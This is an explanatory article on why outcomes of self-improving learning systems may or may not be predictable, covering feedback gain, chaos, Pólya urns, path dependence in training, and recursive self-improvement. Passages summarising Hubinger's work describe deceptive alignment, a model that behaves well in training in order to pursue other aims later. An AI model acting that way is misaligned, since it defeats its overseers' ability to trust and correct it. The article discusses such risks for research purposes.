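# Unpredictability of outcomes in self-improving learning systems driven by positive feedback

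## Positive feedback, chaos and path dependence

Positive feedback occurs when a change in a system's behaviour causes further change in the same direction. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the microphone picks it up again. A learning system is a program that adjusts its behaviour based on data instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Many machine-learning systems contain positive feedback loops. When a system's behaviour helps determine which data it learns from next, a small early difference between two nearly identical systems can grow into a large one.

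Researchers disagree about how far positive feedback limits prediction. Some hold that nobody can predict where a particular self-improving system will end up. Others expect separate runs to reach similar outcomes, or think forecasters can at least estimate the probability of each outcome. Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of growth the feedback produces, and the mathematics for distinguishing these kinds long predates machine learning.

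### Three loops and their gain

The simplest feedback loop runs through the training data. A language model learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. It can then train on text or answers that it or its predecessor produced, which is called self-training. Suppose a model uses a phrase slightly more often than the human writers it learned from. When the next model trains on this model's output, the excess may carry over or grow. One full round, from model to output to next model, is called a generation.

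Reinforcement learning (RL) creates a feedback loop through reward. The model tries different behaviours, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The procedure can reward only behaviours the model has tried. If two methods would solve a problem equally well and the model finds one first by chance, it will use that method more, receive more reward for it, and have fewer opportunities to find the other.

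AI development can also form a feedback loop. AI systems write code, run experiments and propose designs for their successors, which may do the same work better and so help to build still better systems. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Each cycle takes as long as building a new model, and involves people, budgets and hardware as well as software.

The gain of a feedback loop is the size of a difference after one trip round the loop, relative to its size before. With a gain of g, a difference d becomes g × d after one trip and gⁿ × d after n trips. Over fifty trips, a gain of 1.1 multiplies a difference about 117 times, while a gain of 0.9 shrinks it to about half a per cent of its original size. Positive feedback does not guarantee a gain above 1, because something else in the loop, such as a steady supply of fresh human text, may pull every round back towards a common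 point. The gain can also change as the loop runs, since a behaviour that a model already shows 99 per cent of the time has almost no room to become more frequent.

### Plain growth

People use "the butterfly effect" for nearly any process in which something small becomes large. These processes differ greatly in how hard they are to forecast, and simple growth is the easiest.

If two quantities start at 1 and 1.01 and both double at every step, after twenty steps they reach 1,048,576 and about 1,059,062. The gap between them also doubles at every step, growing from 0.01 to more than 10,000, so the loop gain measured on the gap is 2. But the larger quantity is still exactly 1 per cent ahead, so the gain measured on the ratio is 1. A forecaster who misjudges the starting value by 1 per cent therefore stays wrong by 1 per cent, and misjudges when the quantity will reach any given size by only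 about a seventieth of a step.

A mistake about the growth rate causes a larger error. If one quantity doubles at each step and another grows by a factor of 2.02, their ratio grows by 1 per cent a step and reaches 2 after about seventy steps. Even that error builds up smoothly, and a few observations along the way are enough to correct the estimated rate.

*Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (Shukla, 2026) also uses a particle balanced on top of an upside-down bowl to show that exponential separation alone does not make a system chaotic. Two particles released very close together separate exponentially, but their motion stays simple because each runs down its own side and never comes back.

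### Chaos and the prediction horizon

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered a worse kind of divergence by accident, in work at MIT that he first presented in 1960. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account. Lorenz was running a simplified weather model with twelve variables and wanted a closer look at one stretch of a run, so he restarted the computer with numbers from an earlier printout. About an hour later, the machine had simulated about two months of weather, and the new weather looked nothing like the old. The printout had given the numbers to three decimal places, but the machine calculated with more. The rounding errors had roughly doubled every four simulated days until they dominated the results in the second month. This timing is about what one would expect, since ten doublings take forty days and multiply an error about a thousandfold, enough to carry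 it from the third decimal place to the leading digit.

Lorenz published the discovery in 1963, and in 1972 he gave a talk with a title about whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. According to Shukla, the session's convener supplied that title while Lorenz was abroad, and Lorenz's own image had been a sea gull. The effect he found is called sensitivity to initial conditions, meaning that nearly identical starting states lead to very different later states. It does not involve chance, since Lorenz's model gives exactly the same weather when run twice from exactly the same numbers.

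A simple mathematical rule behaves in the same way. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result, and so on. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088 and 0.321, and the sequence never settles into a pattern. If a second sequence starts at 0.300001, the two are still close after ten steps, at 0.0434 and 0.0430, but after twenty they are at 0.94 and 0.03.

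Each step of the rule 4x(1 − x) multiplies a small difference between two sequences by the size of the rule's slope, |4 − 8x|, which is nearly 4 when x is close to 0 or 1 and nearly zero when x is close to one half. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. For a rule like this one, it is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of that multiplier, which is in effect the logarithm of the typical loop gain. *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives the exponent for 4x(1 − x) as ln 2, about 0.69, for almost every starting point. This value can be explained by writing x as sin²(πy/2). The rule for y then doubles y if it is below one half and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. The slope of that rule is 2 in size everywhere, so a small difference in y doubles at every step.

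The exponent gives the prediction horizon, the time after which an initial error has grown too large for a forecast to be useful. An initial error δ grows to about δ × e^(λt) after time t. The forecast fails when this reaches the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, so one sets the two equal and solves for t:

t = ln(tolerance / initial error) / λ

With an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is ln(100,000) / ln 2, or about 17 steps. The two sequences above first differ by more than 0.1 at step 18, which is close for a formula based on an average rate.

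The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy of the starting measurement. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only ln(1,000) / ln 2 steps, or about ten. Each further decimal digit adds about 3.3 steps, no matter how many digits are already known. Having an exact solution does not change this. The rule 4x(1 − x) has one, a formula that gives the value at step n directly from the starting value. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* that the formula's horizon is still about 3.3 steps per digit, because it multiplies the starting angle, and any error in that angle, by 2ⁿ.

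The doubling quantities of the previous section also have a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, since their gap doubles at every step, but they were easy to forecast. They can grow without limit, so the error stays a fixed percentage of the quantity. When a quantity is confined between 0 and 1, the error doubles while the range stays the same, and after enough doublings the error is as large as the range and the forecast contains no information. For this to happen, the process must keep folding separated trajectories back among one another. Shukla compares it to kneading dough, where the baker repeatedly stretches the dough and lays one part over the other until two neighbouring specks of flour could be anywhere. A positive exponent shows only that the process stretches, and chaos also requires folding.

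Pinball is the standard physical example of chaos. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, analyses an idealised table with three round discs, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the next. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance, the ball strikes the disc at a slightly different place, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle of the surface differs by at least the error divided by the radius, and reflection doubles that difference. Over the 5 centimetres to the next disc, the error therefore grows by a factor of at least 2 × 5 / 2 = 5. At that rate, an error the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, reaches 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, enough that the ball may hit the next disc squarely or miss it altogether.

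Cleverness does not change this limit, because the geometry is already simple and fully known. Only more precise measurement would, and quantum mechanics limits how precise a measurement can be. Good players still beat bad ones by a wide margin. Heninger points out that they catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it out of the part of the table where its motion is chaotic. The ability to control a system is therefore separate from the ability to forecast what it would do if left alone.

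According to ChaosBook, an online graduate textbook, the possible paths on a table with only one or two discs would separate and never come near each other again, which makes it a case of plain growth. With three discs, the number of different routes doubles at every bounce. ChaosBook recommends studying the whole set of possible outcomes and the averages over it, which can be quite predictable, instead of trying to predict a single trajectory. For example, nobody with ordinary measurements can predict the value at step 1,000 of a sequence that follows the rule 4x(1 − x), but from almost any starting point the sequence spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1.

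Physicists describe such regularities using attractors. An attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many different starting points, which together form its basin. Lorenz's later model, with three variables, has a chaotic attractor: trajectories converge on the same butterfly-shaped region and then move around it unpredictably. Other attractors are simpler. Motter and Campbell describe a heavily damped pendulum under a regular push, which ends up turning steadily either clockwise or anticlockwise. Each motion has its own basin, so the direction can be safely forecast from most starting positions. But the border between the basins has detail at every scale, and if the pendulum starts close to it, a minute error can change the direction. How unpredictable such a system is therefore depends on where it starts. The same terms apply to learning systems, and mathematicians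 have proved that some groups of learners that adapt to one another are chaotic in the strict sense.

### Path dependence and lock-in

In a chaotic system, a small error at any moment ruins later forecasts. In many other feedback processes, accidents matter a great deal at the beginning but hardly at all later. A process is path-dependent when its end state depends on chance events along the way and the order in which events occur. Mathematicians usually use the Pólya urn to model this.

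An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this without end. The first draw changes the share of red from one half to either two thirds or one third. If the first ball was red, the next is red with probability two thirds. The share of red always approaches a limit, but that limit is random. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) shows that it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a final share near 3 per cent is as likely as one near 50 per cent.

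A short calculation makes this plausible. Two reds in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two blues. That leaves 1/3 for one of each, so 0, 1 and 2 reds are equally likely after two draws. More generally, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many reds and blues it contains, not on their order, and after n draws every number of reds from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1).

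Suppose the urn later holds 60 red balls and 40 blue. Pemantle's theorem still applies, because this is the same as an urn that starts with 60 and 40. The final share of red then follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 101), or just under 5 percentage points. The standard deviation was 29 points at the outset, and it is about 1.5 points when the urn holds 600 red balls and 400 blue.

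The urn becomes predictable because each draw changes its proportions less than the last. With 60 red balls and 40 of another colour, adding a red ball raises the red share only from 60 per cent to 60.4. *The three faces of entropy for complex systems* (Thurner, Corominas-Murtra and Hanel, 2017) describes this as a fall in the strength of reinforcement, which is the number of balls added per draw divided by the number already in the urn. It starts at one half and has dropped to one hundredth by the time the urn holds a hundred balls. The paper also finds that, although nobody can say at the start which colour will lead, the shares of the leader, the runner-up and so on follow a predictable pattern over many urns. If each urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, the leader's final share averages 75 per cent.

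Pólya's urn sits exactly on a boundary. Whatever the present share of red, the expected share after the next draw is the same, so the loop gain on the share is, on average, 1. To see what lies on either side, let the chance of drawing red depend on a power α of the share x:

chance of red = x^α / (x^α + (1 − x)^α)

Setting α to 1 gives the original urn. With α = 2, an urn that is 60 per cent red produces a red draw 69 per cent of the time, so the red share tends to rise. With α = 1/2, the same urn produces a red draw only 55 per cent of the time, so the share tends to fall. When the red share is close to one half, the probability of drawing red differs from one half by about α times as much as the share does, so α acts as a loop gain.

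Pemantle reports that when α is above 1, the share goes to 0 or 1 in the long run with certainty, and early chance fluctuations determine which. After some random moment, every draw from the urn is the same colour. This is lock-in, the point in a path-dependent process after which one outcome keeps reinforcing itself and the others fade. When α is below 1, the share returns to one half from any start, and the effects of early fluctuations disappear. Reinforcement stronger than proportional therefore gives two attractors, at all red and all blue, while weaker reinforcement gives a single attractor at one half.

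The economist W. Brian Arthur brought these urns into economics in the 1980s to explain how one technology displaces another. In his simplest model, new customers choose between two equally good products in proportion to how many people already own each. This is Pólya's urn, and it leads to stable but arbitrary market shares. If a large customer base also makes a product cheaper or more useful, the power rises above 1 and one product eventually takes the whole market, as VHS did against Betamax in videotape. The worse product can win if its disadvantage is not too large. Others have since applied urns to quite different subjects, including police patrols.

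Lock-in can be partial, and it can have a sharp threshold. *Large deviations for generalized Pólya urns with nonbinary increments* (Franchini, 2025) describes a market in which each new customer asks an odd number of earlier customers what they bought, then follows the majority with probability p and does the opposite otherwise. If each customer asks three others, a short calculation shows that the market always returns to an even split when p is below 5/6. Above 5/6, the even split is unstable and the market settles with one product ahead, with shares of about 85 and 15 per cent at p = 0.9. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore makes a predictable outcome unpredictable, because early purchases now determine which product gets the larger share.

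The urn also describes a form of learning from reward. Under the law of effect, a long-standing hypothesis in psychology, an animal or person picks each option with a probability proportional to the total reward that option has brought so far, so rewards act as the balls. Pemantle notes that the experimental record is mixed, with models that fit one experiment often failing on the next, so the urn is safer as an illustration than as a law of behaviour. Suppose one option pays off with probability p and the other with probability q, and a ball is added only when the chosen option pays. If p and q are equal, the outcome is as arbitrary as in Pólya's urn, but if p is larger, the better option eventually takes over, whatever happened early on.

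Settling on the better option can take a very long time. The chance of still choosing the worse option after n draws falls roughly as n to the power −(p − q)/p. With payoffs of 50 and 45 per cent, that power is −0.1, so cutting the chance of a wrong choice tenfold takes ten billion times as many draws. Convergence can also be slow in a variant due to the mathematician Bernard Friedman, in which every draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, the share provably returns to one half, but halving an early lead takes some 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws. A theorem about where a process converges is therefore little help in predicting a training run of fixed length unless it also gives a rate.

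Waiting therefore improves forecasts of a path-dependent process but not of a chaotic one. In the chaotic sequence, forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. A measurement accurate to within a millionth allows a forecast of about 17 steps, whether it is made at step 0 or step 100, and then the sequence has to be measured again. In the Pólya urn, a forecaster knows almost nothing about the final share before the first draw, but once the urn holds a hundred balls, the forecaster can use the current share to predict all later shares to within about five points.

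## The case that specific outcomes cannot be foreseen

There are several separate arguments that nobody can predict where a particular self-improving system will end up. Some are based on the claim that small accidents during learning determine what a model becomes. Others are based on the claim that forecasters may lack the measurements, the intelligence or even the concepts they need. A good reply to one of these arguments often doesn't answer the others.

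### Accidents early in training

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, has a great many adjustable weights, and training changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as "the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of ...". They care most about behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, because two models with the same test scores may still differ there. They are mostly agnostic about whether path dependence is high in practice, but they explain why it might be and what would follow if it were.

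One possible reason is that the same task has several stable solutions, each of them an attractor. Further training would then undo a small push towards a different solution, but not a push large enough to move the network into another basin of attraction.

Another possible reason is that whatever a network learns first can remove the pressure to learn anything else. With the usual training objective, the push that an example exerts on the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The push is therefore fifty times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Suppose a network is being trained to distinguish cows from camels and happens to learn first that cows stand on grass. Once it can use the grass to assign 99 per cent probability to the right answer on most pictures, those pictures hardly push it to learn the shape of a cow.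 A network that learned shapes first might score as well on ordinary photographs, but it would also recognise a cow on a beach.

Hebbar and Hubinger also mention computations that need several steps in a row, none of them useful alone. Training reinforces whatever reduces errors now, so a network may learn the whole computation only if it has already learned the steps for some other purpose.

If path dependence is high, two laboratories could follow nearly the same training recipe and get models with different goals. Hebbar and Hubinger think alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intend, is probably more sensitive to small changes in the recipe than capability is. A laboratory that copied a safe recipe with slight changes might then get an equally capable but unsafe model, with no drop in test scores to reveal the problem. If alignment and capability depended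 on the same details, the flawed copy would also perform badly, and its developers would notice.

High path dependence would also make early interventions powerful, since a few special training examples or a little human feedback at the right moment could determine what the finished model is like. Early checks would be informative too. In one of Hebbar and Hubinger's hypothetical cases, a network develops either a feature that goes with accepting correction from people or one that goes with deception, and whichever is present late in training, before the final phase, persists to the end. As with the urn that already holds a hundred balls, the outcome can be predicted partway through the run, though not before it starts.

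Replies to the post give evidence of both high and low path dependence. Robert Kirk points out that RL runs often give quite different results when they differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. But he doubts that one answer holds for all of machine learning. Hubinger agrees, and adds that developers should treat path dependence as something they can influence through their choice of training process. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, offers induction heads as a case of low path dependence. These are parts of a language model that detect a repeated sequence and continue it as before. They form suddenly, at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes and designs.

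The answer may also depend on what one compares. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) reports an experiment in which networks learned three small tasks: recognising the phases of a simple model of a magnet, adding numbers that wrap round as on a clock, and reading handwritten digits. Networks learned each task in one of two ways, either steadily or by "grokking", in which a network learns the general rule only long after it has fitted its training examples. The route affected how the networks encoded what they learned more than it affected what they learned.

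Another exchange under the post shows that a training process can be predictable yet easy to divert. One commenter describes a small network that learns to draw a boundary between two classes of points. If training penalises large weights for the first 100 steps and then drops the penalty, the network settles on a different boundary from the usual one and keeps it for at least 5,000 more steps. Random starting weights might almost never lead to that boundary. But picking out even an outcome with a probability of one in 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, and a simple change to the training procedure can supply that much. The commenter's opponent accepted this but refused to call it path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference on ordinary runs.

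That reply is right about forecasting as long as everyone follows the recipe. A forecaster who does not know what a developer changed in the first hundred steps will predict the outcome much less accurately. The 5,000 steps also do not prove that the effect is permanent, because an early lead fades very slowly in some urn models.

### A learner that writes its own data

In ordinary next-word training, the text is fixed before the run begins, so the model's mistakes do not alter what it learns from. Replying to Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one writer therefore expected the path dependence that matters for safety to come mainly from a model's influence on its own training data and reward. That influence is present by default in RL, and also in active learning, where the model helps choose which examples people label for it. The writer also expected chains of reasoning to bring this feedback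 loop to language models, since a model can learn from reasoning it wrote itself. Developers have since made RL on such reasoning a standard stage of training.

The feedback loop could amplify an irrelevant habit by chance when a model has few correct answers to learn from. Suppose the model solves a hard problem in two out of ten attempts, and half of all its answers begin by restating the question, a habit unrelated to correctness. There is an even chance that the two correct answers are alike in this respect. If both restate the question, training strengthens the habit along with the solution, and the next batch of answers contains more of it. With twenty correct answers, the chance that all of them are alike falls to about one in 500,000.

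Large batches therefore remove most of the luck from any single round, but they do not make the outcome predictable if the loop gain on the habit is above 1. The argument shows where unpredictability is likely to arise. How much there is depends on the gain, which has to be measured.

Ordinary next-word training is exempt from this feedback only within a single run. In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, Forethought considers it plausible that one model's behaviour influences later models, through text developers generate for training and through AI-written text on the internet. Developers can probably correct a narrow, noticeable habit by adding examples of the opposite. Forethought expects broad attitudes and goals to be harder to correct. If one generation acquired them by accident, they would be harder to remove from the next, and people might not notice them until several generations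 had inherited them.

### What no forecaster can measure

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that greater intelligence would not make some outcomes predictable, and compares three games. Most children learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess allowed much better play than humans had achieved, as computers have shown since 1997. In pinball, chaos stops any player from planning a shot more than a few bounces ahead.

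Heninger calculated that error grows fivefold with each bounce, so even a thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only about four bounces. AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to weather more than ten days ahead and to the human brain. Where brain activity is chaotic, errors typically multiply within less than a second, so even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon diverge from the original. In that case, an AI could not predict exactly what a person will do by simulating them.

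AI Impacts qualifies the argument by noting that it is hard to prove a system with many variables is chaotic. It adds that where chaos does exist, engineers can often remove it or steer the system into one pattern of motion instead of another. A double pendulum, for example, swings chaotically when left alone, but a fast enough vibration can hold it upright. Averages may also stay predictable, as with climate.

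People carry out long plans in a chaotic world, mostly by relying on the parts that behave regularly and correcting course as they go, so the argument from chaos does not rule out effective planning. Anyone claiming that a superintelligence could plan little better than people would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities. AI Impacts itself thinks it unlikely that people using narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

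A training run also differs from a pinball table in having no measurement error at the start, because a computer stores every weight exactly. A developer who repeats a run with the same seed, data and arithmetic gets the same model. Imprecise information matters when training depends on something outside the computer, such as conversations with users, or when the forecaster knows another laboratory's recipe only roughly. For a developer's own run, the obstacle is the computation required, because the only certain way to learn what the run produces may be to carry it out, and by then it is too late for a forecast.

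### Predicting a more intelligent system

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction and does not depend on chaos or on training. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions by doing whatever they predicted, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so the person cannot make the predictions.

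The proof shows only that a person cannot predict every decision correctly, so it still allows for someone who predicts all but one. Its middle step also assumes that the person makes the predictions unaided. Somebody who ran a copy of the system would know its decisions without being clever enough to reach them. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, therefore limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid". Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

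Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which proves that no general method can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. He also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them. Neither prevents people from predicting a particular program or its large-scale behaviour. Yampolskiy reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified versions of some irreducible systems that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without the small-scale detail.

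The best-known reply uses the example of IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, because otherwise they could have played as well themselves, but they knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state, in which we are less sure of a program's moves and more sure of their result, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

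Arbital describes an imaginary chess program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unexpected move is probably strong if Deep Blue made it and a blunder if RandomBlue did. The forecast of the result therefore depends on the observer's beliefs about Deep Blue's goal and its ability to achieve it, which the move probabilities leave out.

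This reply holds only under certain conditions. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, a passenger can predict that a friend will drive to the airport without knowing any of the turns, but only if the friend wants to go there. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) adds that the setting must be limited. A novice cannot imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. We cannot rule out actions in this way for a system that acts in the wider world.

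Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, whereas a modern AI system acquires whatever goals it has through training on data and a reward that its developers choose. If accidents of training can change those goals, a forecaster may be sure that a capable system will achieve its goals without knowing what they are. The chess reply therefore answers Yampolskiy's proof but not the arguments from path dependence and self-written data.

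The philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection, which Yampolskiy quotes, has the same weakness. Bostrom suggests that the plausible values of a superintelligence's creators are few, and that each defines an attractor into which the world could settle. This limits the possible futures to a short list only if the creators succeed in passing their values on. Michael Nielsen's objection, that the laws of physics exclude some futures whatever an AI's goals are, does not depend on that assumption, but those laws still leave a great many futures open.

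### Recursive self-improvement without a framework

When AI systems build their successors, each system must approve a more capable design without knowing exactly what the new system will do, just as Deep Blue's programmers had to. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people are in an even worse position than this suggests, because they lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

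Part of the evidence comes from a meeting that the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI held in October 2026. Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The members filled a spreadsheet with conditions that had little in common. Some wanted better cybersecurity first, and others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems. Another condition was that the AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members were picturing different outcomes.

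Conitzer does not see how anyone would argue that one of the following outcomes of AI self-improvement is likely and another is not. The process might stall and leave somewhat better AI of the present kind. If it accelerated, it might produce a far stronger version of today's AI that still worked mainly through computers, or AI that ran factories and robots but reasoned in terms people could follow. It might also produce AI that understood the world through concepts beyond human understanding, in which case people could not give it a useful opinion.

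Whether to start the process depends on that missing forecast. Conitzer imagines two parties, each of which gains 1 by starting the process but causes expected damage r to both. Suppose the damage from two processes adds up. If r is 1/4, both parties are better off when both start than when neither does. If r is 3/4, each party gains by starting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is 3/2, starting harms even the party that does it.

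Suppose instead that either all such processes are safe or all are disastrous, so that a second one adds no risk. At r = 3/2, neither party has a reason to start if the other holds back, but if one starts, the other loses nothing more by joining in. Anyone who cannot estimate r, or how the risks combine, does not know which of these situations the parties are in.

Conitzer's claim is about the present state of knowledge, so a good enough theory would refute it, and partial theories exist. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) considers a coding system that consists of a model with fixed weights and a scaffold, the changeable prompts, tools and code around it. If the set of changes the system can reach stays fixed and quality has a ceiling, its improvements must have diminishing returns. The system can escape them only if that set keeps expanding. Fixed weights don't guarantee that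 the set stays fixed, because the system may be rewriting its own scaffold. An observer can check whether the set is expanding, but this helps predict only the shape of growth and gives little indication of what a system that kept growing would do.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) collects results that favour modest outcomes. Self-training without any outside signal tends to make models worse, and limits on computing power and other physical resources may prevent growth faster than exponential. The survey also notes that none of these results limits what bounded self-improvement could achieve under human direction. The results make some extreme outcomes less likely, but Conitzer's working group cannot tell from them which kind of AI to prepare for.

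### Evidence that would count against this view

Hebbar and Hubinger propose measuring how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and how well one finished run predicts another with slightly different settings. Close agreement between runs would be the most direct evidence against the view that outcomes cannot be foreseen, provided the agreement extended to goals and to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence would be stronger if networks reached the same result after learning things in a different order, or after developers had nudged them early on. If the runs differed but each could be predicted from its own midpoint, the view would hold only for predictions made before training. The view would have the most support if both kinds of prediction were poor.

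To test this argument on learners that generate their own training data, researchers can start several copies with slightly different habits and track the differences over many rounds. If the differences shrink under the kind of RL that developers actually use, the loop gain is below 1 and the argument fails for those habits.

Yampolskiy's proof follows from his definition of superintelligence, so no experiment can refute it, but experiments can show whether it matters. Forecasters could record which goals and behaviours they expect from a system more capable than themselves, with a probability for each, before anyone trains it. If such forecasts were consistently accurate, people could foresee what they most need to know without predicting the system's individual actions. Conitzer's argument would no longer be convincing if separate groups used the same framework to predict what a round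 of recursive self-improvement would produce, agreed with one another, and turned out to be right.

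## The case that outcomes can be foreseen

Some researchers expect separate runs to end in nearly the same place because they think chance events along the way have no lasting effect. Others accept that individual runs may end differently but expect the probability of each outcome to be stable enough to forecast.

### Runs that end in the same place

A training method has low path dependence if similar runs produce essentially the same model whatever happens early in training. The final model then depends only on the training data and the method's inductive biases, which are its built-in preferences among models that fit the data. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, illustrates these biases with a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Colour and shape each separate the training examples perfectly, but the training method consistently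 favours colour, so the network always sorts by colour when the colours are swapped.

Training often favours simple rules. A large network has far more weights than it needs, and many more settings of those weights produce a given simple rule than a given complicated one. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that training produces a particular solution with about the same probability as drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that perform well. This suggests that the likelihood of a solution depends little on the path training takes.

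Hubinger's other main example is grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic eventually arrives at the exact algorithm, apparently regardless of what it did before. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence on this evidence, but still considered high path dependence plausible. A 2026 conference talk, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, reports on language models with 1.7 billion weights that differed only in their seed, the order of their data or the subset of data they saw. Their outputs differed but became more alike as training went on. This trend would be expected under low path dependence, though the outputs may still differ when training stops.

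Developers may stop training large language models too early for differences between runs to disappear. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM* points out that these models are typically trained on each text only once, and that training ends well before the point where more of it would change little. It infers that fine-tuning, meaning further training on narrower data, will be path-dependent for these models. If so, different runs would rely on different internal mechanisms and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

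Low path dependence mainly lets a developer predict the second training run from the first. Predicting the first requires knowing which solution the method tends to produce, and Hubinger thinks researchers understand these inductive biases poorly. The runs could also all produce the same bad result. Hubinger's subject is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later. Nobody can distinguish such a model by its behaviour during training from one that shares its developers' aims, so the method's inductive biases determine which of them appears. If those biases favour the deceptive model and path dependence is low, every laboratory using a similar method gets the same failure.

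The evidence so far comes mostly from networks that cannot affect their own training data. When a listener at his talk asked about models that can, Hubinger replied that the situation basically does not change, because everything before the first opportunity for a catastrophic action can be counted as training. That defines where training ends but does not show that separate runs still converge when each produces its own data. For one idealised kind of learner, there is a proof that separate runs converge in probability.

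### A chain of learners

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, study how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In their model, a learner sees some data, infers a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. It then applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data:

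posterior of h = prior of h × probability of the data under h / total probability of the data

Finally, the learner samples from the posterior. If the posterior gives a hypothesis a probability of 20 per cent, the learner adopts it 20 per cent of the time.

Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, have priors of 0.7 and 0.3. A learner who holds A produces the datum "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1. For a learner who holds B, these probabilities are reversed. The next learner sees one datum. If it is "a", the posterior of A is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or 0.955. If it is "b", the posterior of A is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or 0.206.

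If the previous learner held A, the next one therefore holds A with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 = 0.880. If the previous learner held B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.281. Repeating the calculation gives the chance that a later learner holds A:

| Generations after the start | Chain that starts with A | Chain that starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 88.0% | 28.1% |
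| 2 | 80.8% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 76.4% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 69.6% |

Each generation multiplies the difference between the columns by the loop gain, which is 0.880 − 0.281, or about 0.6. Because the gain is below 1, the difference shrinks, and less than 1 per cent of the starting difference remains after ten generations. Both columns approach 70 per cent, the prior of A.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that this holds for any number of hypotheses. If one learner holds each hypothesis h with its prior probability, P(h), then the data d that this learner produces have the probability P(d) used in Bayes' rule. The chance that the next learner adopts h is the sum, over all possible data, of P(h given d) × P(d). By Bayes' rule, each term equals P(h) × P(d given h). The probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1, so the sum is P(h). Once the chain reaches the prior,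 it therefore stays there.

The other half of the proof is a standard theorem about random processes. The chain approaches the prior from any start if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. Griffiths and Kalish give an intuitive explanation, which is that the starting data enter the chain only once, while the prior acts in every generation.

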